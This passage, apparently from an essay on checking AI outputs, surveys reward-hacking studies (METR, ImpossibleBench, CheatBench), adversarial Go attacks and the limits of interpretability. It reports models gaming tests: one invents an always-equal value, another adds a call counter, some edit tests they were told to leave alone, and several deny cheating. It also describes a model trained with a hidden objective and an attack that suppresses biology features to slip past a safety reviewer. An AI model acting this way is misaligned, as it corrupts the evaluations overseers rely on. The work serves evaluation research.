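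On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR staff found these runs by inspecting implausibly high scores, then reading every run of the tasks where they had found hacks. Looking for high scores doesn't work on pass-or-fail tasks, because a successful hack gets the same score as an honest solution. For those tasks, METR had another language model pick out suspicious runs, which staff then reviewed by hand.

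When staff tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they agreed on two hacks. The language model found two more, and looking at high scores found one more. Biologists estimate animal populations from overlaps of this kind:

estimated total = (found by one method × found by the other) ÷ found by both

Here the estimate is (4 × 3) ÷ 2, or six hacks, one more than the five METR knew about. With such small numbers, it is little better than a guess, and it will be too low if some hacks are hard to find with either method.

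On HCAST, a set of mostly pass-or-fail software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, and on one of its tasks METR eventually found a hack in every run. A likely reason is that RE-Bench let the model read the whole scoring function, though its tasks may also have been harder.

o3 had much more information about what its users wanted than Pomerleau's network, which had only his steering. When METR asked o3 whether the plan to return the scoring code's own answer followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. But this information made little difference to what o3 did. In another experiment, METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts.

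METR had trouble classifying some runs. In one task, models often assumed that the answers to a programming contest were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers there. METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted that it was not clearly cheating. It left another task out of its count because the models that kept using forbidden operations might have forgotten the rule. Reviewers often needed specialist knowledge to tell whether a high-scoring solution was "a clever optimization or a brittle hack".

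### Tests that no correct program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found a way to avoid that judgement. They took programming tasks from two existing collections, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, and altered the tests so that they contradicted the task. They did this in two ways. If the description implies that a function should return 4 for an input of 2:

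- the "one-off" version changes a test so that it requires 5
- the "conflicting" version keeps the test that requires 4 and adds another that requires 5.

In an ordinary benchmark, a program gets the same score whether it passes by doing what the description asks or by exploiting the tests. Here, a program that does what the description asks returns 4 and fails the test that requires 5, so any program that passes has departed from the description. Researchers can establish this without reading the code or guessing what the model was trying to do.

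The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. The models could not pass the tests while following these instructions, but they could still respond correctly by stopping and explaining the problem. OpenAI's audit showed that SWE-bench Verified already contained some tests that accidentally contradicted their descriptions, but here the researchers knew where every contradiction was.

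A language model had altered the tests, so the team had to check them. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the new tests on the original programmer's fix and on the code before the fix. If either passed, the task was not impossible and they removed it. This eliminated 8.8 per cent of the one-off versions and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones, and 349 tasks remained in each set.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single function instead of a whole project. To pass a pair of tests that required a value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 invented a type of value that counts as equal to any text. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got past another contradiction by adding a counter that made the program give a different answer the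 second time a test called it.

The conflicting version gives stronger proof because no function that gives consistent answers can return both 4 and 5 for the same input, however someone reads the description. A one-off test contradicts the task only if the description settles the answer. If it doesn't, a model could reasonably treat the test as a clarification. In an experiment that hid the tests, the models hardly ever passed, which gives some reassurance that they were not arriving at the altered answers just by reading the description.

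A pass still does not show that a model meant to deceive anyone. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, object that when tests are inconsistent, a model may repair the test and openly say so, which many users would welcome. Claude models did pass mainly by editing tests, and Sonnet 3.7 explained one such edit in a comment, but it had been explicitly told not to change the tests. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* raises the objection that contradictory tasks are artificial, but also reports that models exploit the scoring of difficult, realistic tasks.

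Every pass on these tasks is a violation, so Zhong and colleagues could measure what reduces the rate of violations. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92 per cent when instructed to pass all the tests, and 1 per cent when instructed to stop if a test was flawed. After the same change, o3 still passed 33 per cent. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent when it was given the option to abandon the task and call for a person. That option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

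### Rates for 2026 models

Anthropic runs a similar test on its own models. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a hack rate of 37.5 per cent for that model on impossible coding problems, against 45 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to hack, the rates were 20 and 37.5 per cent respectively. The problems may differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so these figures are safer to compare with each other than with GPT-5's 76 per cent.

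CheatBench, which Phan and colleagues released in September 2026, uses tasks without contradictions. Each task looks possible and clearly calls for the agent to do the work itself, but the researchers have left an accessible way to cheat. In one task, the agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the picture's hidden data points to a file containing the coordinates. An agent that notices the pointer counts as cheating only if it tries to read the file.

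The overall rate averages ten kinds of task. Two of them show how much it can hide:

| Agent | Mathematical research | Software engineering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82% | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 53% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95% | 0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 68% | 75% |
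| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 5% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 15% | 78% |

In the mathematical tasks, cheating meant opening an archive that supposedly contained the proof, and in the software engineering tasks it meant looking for the existing fix. GPT-6 Astra never looked for the fix, so a developer who tested it only on code would have wrongly concluded that it did not cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 games, likewise found that how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict how often it cheated in another.

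It is unclear whether the problem is getting worse. Phan and colleagues report that, on matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted clues than newer models did and acted on fewer of those they found. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that violations on five agent benchmarks generally rose from one release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but that the rates also depend on which loopholes each task left open.

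*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a November study of eight models on twenty coding tasks, concludes from results for Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic's recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users had reported. That may be true of coding, but Fable 5.1's 46 per cent on CheatBench makes it doubtful that this holds more generally. The study also shows how easily a detector can raise a false alarm. On one task it flagged every model for inspecting the system's build configuration, although this was part of repairing the build failure they had been asked to fix.

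Rates in security tests were lower. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded cheating rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Even a moderate rate of cheating can make a measurement useless. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports an estimate of more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers neither figure reliable. Counting every hack as a failure may underestimate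 the model, because it might have succeeded honestly in some of those runs if the loophole had not been there.

### Go programs that lose to bad play

KataGo, a freely available Go program, is much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well.

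In the best-known version of the attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, although a competent amateur would see the danger. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat KataGo consistently without computer help.

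KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, and people had judged its strength by its results against other strong players. Neither a copy of KataGo nor a good human would normally play in this clumsy way, so the weakness rarely made it lose. Comparing KataGo with a rival program would not have reliably exposed the weakness either, because the same attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. KataGo was strong against normal opponents, but people had taken this as evidence of a more general understanding of the game.

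To fix this, KataGo's developers trained it on games of this kind, but Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted. In 2024 Tom Tseng and others from the group tested three defences more thoroughly. They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, alternated many rounds of training between attacker and defender, and replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

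### How people found the faults

The X-ray researchers found the shortcuts their systems were using by testing them on new data. This is slow and expensive, because someone has to obtain and label images from another hospital, but it shows how well a system does the work it is supposed to do. It also requires no theory of what might be wrong. Zech and colleagues could see that their network did worse in Indiana before they knew about scanners with reversed colours.

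A sceptical outsider found the fault in Sakana's results using only the published code, and could not have done so if the company had released the speeds without the kernels. Developers can also be suspicious of their own results. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how a model in training at their company, Poolside, improved by 20 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend. Its score of about 64 per cent would have put it at the top of the public ranking, but it had made no such gain on other benchmarks. The task files turned out to include the projects' histories, which the model had exploited. A hack that added only two points, or that worked on every benchmark, would have been much harder to notice.

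UK AISI tried the easier method of asking models whether they had cheated, but the models did not consistently admit to it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

Purpose-built tests such as ImpossibleBench measure how often models commit violations, so developers can use them to compare models or check whether a new instruction helps. But these tests detect only the kinds of violation their designers prepared for. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on CheatBench means only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planted.

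An opponent trained to beat a system, like the one that beat KataGo, can find a weakness that nobody had thought of, because training searches for whatever wins. Training requires a quick and reliable way to tell when the opponent has won, which the rules of Go provide. Someone could train an opponent to produce X-rays that fool a pneumonia detector, but a radiologist would have to judge from each image whether the detector was wrong.

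## Can reviewers or interpretability tools tell an error from a valid solution?

When developers have no rule for checking whether an output is right, they usually ask someone who knows the subject. Experts easily catch absurd answers but have more trouble with a plausible answer that a network reached by a bad rule. Developers often hope to find the bad rule by getting an explanation of the answer or examining the network's internals.

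### Doctors and a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* that tested this hope. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time.

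A reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. When they also saw a heatmap, which marks the parts of the X-ray the model relied on, the gain was 4.4 points. The researchers also tested models they had deliberately biased, including one that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62 per cent, without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, though a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit from the heatmaps.

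The problem was visible in the heatmaps, which for patients over 80 could highlight areas of low bone density, a sign of age and not of pneumonia. A clinician who saw this still had to work out that the model was relying on age, then disregard its confident answer. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and "what the explanation is communicating".

A heatmap also shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features the network detected there. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network could identify the hospital from most regions of an X-ray. A heatmap centred on the lungs would have reassured a radiologist even if the network had been using those pixels to recognise the scanner.

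Explanations add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on explanations in medicine is generally weak.

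Extra information can also make people less critical. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) had people judge whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam, with help from a discriminatory model. Some participants saw the model's accuracy statistics alongside the explanation. Such statistics can be true without showing whether the model treats people fairly, but the study concludes that such information leads people to support the model without good reason.

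### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

Machine learning practitioners might do better than clinicians, who are busy and mostly have never trained a network. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue to every training picture in one class. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

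They then checked whether each network used the cue. They added the cue to pictures that lacked it and that the network had not put in the chosen class, then counted how often the network switched to that class. They called the network faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue. They then had a set of networks whose faults they knew, which developers rarely have.

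When a picture contained the tag, heatmaps of the faulty networks highlighted it, so a developer who already suspected the tag could confirm the suspicion. But on pictures without the tag, the heatmaps gave no reliable sign of a fault, and they were poor at revealing the blur even on blurred pictures. They also tended to give false alarms by highlighting the tag in networks that ignored it.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The median answers were:

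| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. This is some improvement, but people who are unsure of a model may well keep using it. The influential training pictures lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had both the warning and the scores for named concepts, and those scores help only if somebody has thought of the right concept to test.

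*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different methods do this. Another approach is to look for exceptions in the data. Suppose a program that classifies film reviews might have learned to treat the word "Oscar" as a sign of a positive review. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a test that would count how often the program labels negative reviews containing the word as positive. If it makes this mistake more often than on negative reviews without the word, it is probably relying on the word.

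This test is simple and needs no heatmap, but it works only if the data contain exceptions. The COVID-19 data DeGrave and colleagues used had none, because no negative X-ray came from the same collection as the positive ones.

### When the experts disagree

In those studies, the researchers knew the right diagnosis or had built the fault themselves. Nobody can check a judgment of a research proposal this way, because the proposal's value may become clear only years later, if at all. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used research proposals to test whether AI models can judge ideas about AI safety as experienced researchers do.

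A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, sometimes finding that one of them had misread a proposal, and revised their scores. Agreement reached 68 per cent among the revised judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about.

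For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. A stricter comparison gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the pairs.

The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' judgement on 60 per cent of the pairs. The margin of error was about ten points, so this is barely better than chance. Most of the other models did no better than chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When the researchers removed the question, the models did 17 points better on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

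Models of that generation were therefore poor substitutes for an expert reviewer, at least for this kind of judgement. The 77 per cent figure is weaker evidence of how good the experts are. It measures agreement on pairs selected because one researcher had a clear preference, and experts can agree and be wrong. If a proposal was excellent for a reason most of them had missed, a model that preferred it would have been marked wrong. Unexpected valid solutions carry this risk, as the physicists who corrected their own reference answers discovered.

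### A second network to explain the first

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on anyone's opinion of the output by examining how the network produced it. In a language model, the activity at each layer is a long list of numbers, 768 of them for each word or part of a word in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. Because of superposition, the numbers have no clear meanings of their own. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a replacement network that translates the list into features and then uses the features to rebuild the list:

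features = φ(W₁ × activity + b₁)

rebuilt activity = W₂ × features + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and φ is an activation function that typically turns low scores into zeros. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activity accurately with as few active features as possible. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, but only a small fraction are active at a time. Another language model then reads passages that activate each feature and writes a label for it, such as "mold growth and health implications".

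Suppose an autoencoder is applied to the two neurons that stored dogs, rain and Tuesday. It uses the rows of that table as its weights, sets negative scores to zero and has no constants. Given the activity for rain alone, it turns on the rain feature and rebuilds the activity exactly. When dogs and rain occur together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder turns on the right two features at 0.5 each, but the activity it rebuilds is about (0.25, 0.43), half as strong as the original. A later layer that received the rebuilt activity might behave differently, even though the autoencoder turned on the right features.

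A transcoder is a similar network that takes the same input as one of the model's computing blocks and predicts the block's output. With either kind, a researcher who reports that a model "represents" disease when it reads a request is claiming that the label describes the feature, that the replacement network matches the model on this request, and that the model uses the feature to produce its answer. Training encourages a close match on ordinary text, but it does not guarantee a close match on any particular input or accurate labels.

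Each of these claims is open to doubt. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) cite research in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights received labels that scored about as well as those for properly trained networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so sensible-looking labels are weak evidence about what a model has learned. They also cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features.

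### Same sentence, different features

Ladner and Althoff tested whether features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. In five fairly small models with published weights, they compared the 20 most active features before and after changing a sentence in one of three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the main words before a chosen word, or having a language model rewrite the whole sentence. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. An index of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features appear in both sets.

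Converted in this way, their averages across layers for sparse autoencoders are roughly:

| Model | Features kept after one synonym | After replacing all main words | After a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 9 | 7 |

A full rewrite replaced most of the leading features in GPT-2 and the Qwen model, but well under half in the other three models. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about two of the 20 leading features remained. The results for transcoders were also mixed.

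In their most worrying example, a request asks how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight leading features concerned biology, and a safety reviewer might have blocked the request because of them. After the attack, all four disappeared, leaving features for topics such as research methods and professional accountability. The researchers used a synonym swap, such as "somebody" for "someone", only to define a small range of internal activity. They then searched that range for the point that best suppressed the biological features. An attacker who could only type requests might be unable to reach that point.

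The autoencoder is not necessarily at fault when the features change. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21 per cent of the one-word changes, and if the model processes the sentence differently, its features should change too. Some synonyms may also have altered the meaning, since their source dictionary lists eight senses for "culture", for example.

To separate the two problems, Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed upper limit on how far the replacement network could depart from the model over a small range of inputs. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder to keep this limit low reduced it by about 90 per cent. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 leading features when the wording changed, which they attribute mainly to GPT-2 being fragile. Better training can therefore make the replacement network match the model more closely, but its readings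 will still be erratic if the model is.

### Do two researchers find the same circuit?

Other researchers look for circuits, small sets of a model's parts that together produce some behaviour. If a developer could find the circuit for a task, they might see whether a surprising answer came from the usual method or from something else. This would require the circuit to be much the same each time the model does the task, and different from the circuits for other tasks.

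Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked both requirements on five models and six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts that seemed to matter most. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with large parts, such as whole computing blocks, and once with single neurons.

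When circuits consisted of large parts of the model, typically 78 to 89 per cent of the parts selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit, depending on the method used to find it. But switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 to 5.4 points more than switching off the circuits for other tasks, because most of these parts did general work. When circuits consisted of neurons, switching off a task's own circuit did far more damage than switching off another task's, but only about 4 per cent of the neurons selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit.

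The two search methods also found different circuits for the same task. Their circuits of large parts overlapped with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, whereas the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did.

Researchers usually choose between candidate circuits by replacing the signals from the rest of the model and checking how closely the output matches the original. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score on this test was worse at reproducing the model's answers. They think this is partly because the replacement signals create conditions that would never occur in the working model. When they restored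 some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the circuit that better reproduced the model's answers got the better score in 96.

These results cast more doubt on circuits that a program extracted and nobody tested further than on detailed case studies. They do not overturn studies such as the one on Llama's adding neurons, where the researchers predicted what copying activity between questions would do and then tried it.

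In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. They hope that internal evidence will reveal failures that behavioural tests miss, but say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of the methods' risks.

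### Searching for a planted objective

Interpretability has also had successes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up a blind test with a model they had trained to have a bad objective. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it did not belong. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents.

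Four teams who knew nothing about this training had to look for worrying behaviour and work out its cause. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. All three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

A person reading a few ordinary conversations would probably have missed the objective, so this is good evidence that skilled people with enough access can find a hidden fault. It also shows how an imperfect replacement network can be useful. A team can treat a suspicious feature as a lead and check it against the training data or the model's behaviour. A wrong label then wastes some time but need not lead to a wrong conclusion.

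The test was easier than most real cases in one way, because the training data contained plain English descriptions of the flaws the model was exploiting. Pomerleau's network had no comparable document about grass in its training data. The teams also knew they were looking for something worrying, whereas a developer who sees a strange but harmless output does not know whether there is anything to find. The experiment does not show how often the same methods would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

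### The asthma rule

Developers can use a model that people can read instead of explaining an opaque network. Caruana, Lou and colleagues make the best-known argument for doing so in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

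Another program in the project learned readable rules from the same sort of data. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew it would be dangerous to base treatment on this rule. The pattern in the data was real, though, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and a hospital that relied on the network might have sent these patients home. The team could have corrected for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, so they chose logistic regression.

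Caruana and colleagues later used a type of model that is easy to read but more flexible than logistic regression. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Training can give each f any shape, and a doctor can view it as a graph. The model can also include contributions from pairs of facts. Suppose that having asthma contributes −0.3 (an invented figure). From this single number, the doctor can tell that asthma multiplies the odds of death by e^−0.3, or about 0.74. The real model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and the researchers could see this and remove the contribution. The model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than that of a random forest, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees.

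The asthma rule was visible in the model, but recognising it as an error required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. The rule would have been acceptable for a different purpose, such as estimating how many current patients will die under existing care. A real protective effect that was new to medicine would have looked just as strange on the graph, and doctors might have removed it too.

### The case for readable models, and its price

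In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and users do not know which cases those are. For decisions such as bail or medical treatment, she recommends that developers use a model whose actual calculation people can follow.

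Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When many different models fit the data about equally well, she expects that at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. This is the same underspecification that made D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers hard to choose between, but Rudin sees it as an opportunity. If held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish the models, a developer can choose the readable one without giving up accuracy.

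Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, like Caruana's data, and harder to apply to pictures and text. A doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how the risk changes with the brightness of one pixel, and no short formula can do what a language model does. Researchers have built image classifiers that justify an answer by comparing parts of a picture with typical examples, but a person still has to judge whether the resemblance is relevant. Where a readable model really is less accurate, refusing the opaque one can also harm people. The hospitals in the 1990s had a good reason to refuse it, but they accepted a score of 0.77 instead of 0.86.

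Some researchers are trying to make language models more readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), trained small models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They could then trace, for example, how a model trained on Python code selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text, using only a handful of neurons and connections. But they estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, which rules the method out for the largest models at present.

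Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks of about 416 million weights to predict the next step in short logical proofs. In some versions they kept up to 90 per cent of the weights at zero. With three quarters of the weights at zero, a network was still accurate when its training examples varied little in layout, but accuracy dropped when they varied more.

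Even with these networks, the method of comparison can mislead a researcher. Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads, the parts that move information between words, in an ordinary network and in a sparse one. Many heads had tied scores. The two lists overlapped a great deal when the program broke ties by a fixed rule, but the overlap fell sharply when it broke them at random.

They had more success separating the parts of a sparse network used only for proofs that combine several rules. Removing these parts made the network worse at combined proofs but left its accuracy on single-rule proofs largely intact. They could measure this without judging the network's reasoning because they had generated every proof themselves and knew the correct next step.

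## Can a result be checked without understanding the system that produced it?

Scientists who use a network to look for something new have no list of right answers to check its output against. Duede argues that they can still ignore its inner workings if the network only suggests a hypothesis, which they then justify by other means.

### A hint about knots

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, from the context of justification, in which they give reasons to believe it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but the reasons to believe it have to come from experiments. Duede places opaque networks in the context of discovery.

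His main example is a 2021 project by Alex Davies, Petar Veličković and colleagues. To a mathematician, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Some of the numbers that describe knots are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds were connected, but their intuition was too vague to turn into a conjecture. The team proceeded as follows:

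1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time on held-out knots, against 25 per cent for guessing, so there was probably some relationship to find.
2. They calculated how strongly the network's error depended on each measurement. Three measurements stood out, which together make up two quantities called λ and μ.
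3. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope (the real part of λ/μ), and conjectured how it was related to the signature.
4. They constructed awkward knots that violated the first version of the conjecture, revised it, and proved the result.

The theorem covers a large class called hyperbolic knots. For some constant c, every such knot satisfies

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume × (injectivity radius)⁻³

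The slope is therefore roughly twice the signature. It can differ more from that value for knots with a large volume or a small injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the surrounding space gets.

Nothing in the proof refers to the network. If the 78 per cent had been an accident of the dataset, the mathematicians would have wasted some time but would not have proved anything false. One could object that the second step was a form of interpretability, but Duede replies that the step concerned only the inputs, which were never opaque, and that the team could have found the same three measurements more slowly by trying different combinations.

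Duede's other example is less clear-cut. Geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks occur. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. By comparing the network's maps with known physical quantities, they found three that explained nearly all the variation in its predictions, and used them to improve the theory. Duede says the revised theory is supported by physics and by its own predictive success. But unlike the knot theorem, it has no proof. If the geophysicists chose the three quantities because they matched the network's maps, the theory may repeat the network's mistakes, and only a test on other earthquakes would show whether it does.

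Duede's argument does not apply when the network's output is itself the finding, as with a predicted protein structure, or the basis for a serious decision, such as a diagnosis. If a rescue service sent its crews wherever the network predicted aftershocks, it would be relying on the network rather than on geophysics. Duede thinks that in these cases a good record on held-out data does not meet the standards of most sciences, and that justification will usually require access to the network's reasoning.

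This last step seems too strong. People wanted to use the Princeton group's chip designs directly, and engineers could justify using one by building and measuring it. Whether people need to understand the network depends on whether they can check its output another way, and the available checks vary widely in what they require.

### Seventeen million lines

A computer can check a mathematical proof regardless of who or what wrote it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step applies a rule to earlier steps. If those steps include "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", a rule permits "12 is even". The checking program only has to confirm that the new step follows from the earlier ones by that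 rule, so it does not matter why the author took the step or how many others the author tried first.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof itself, which was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper.

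A day later, Lean's users certified the proof in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard that had appeared eight days before the proof:

- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that wrote it, more than a year before the proof, so nobody had shaped the statement to suit the proof.
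- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got identical files.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** Somebody could have changed a definition or slipped in an extra axiom anywhere in the 17 million lines. The community therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that this was what Alpöge had proved.
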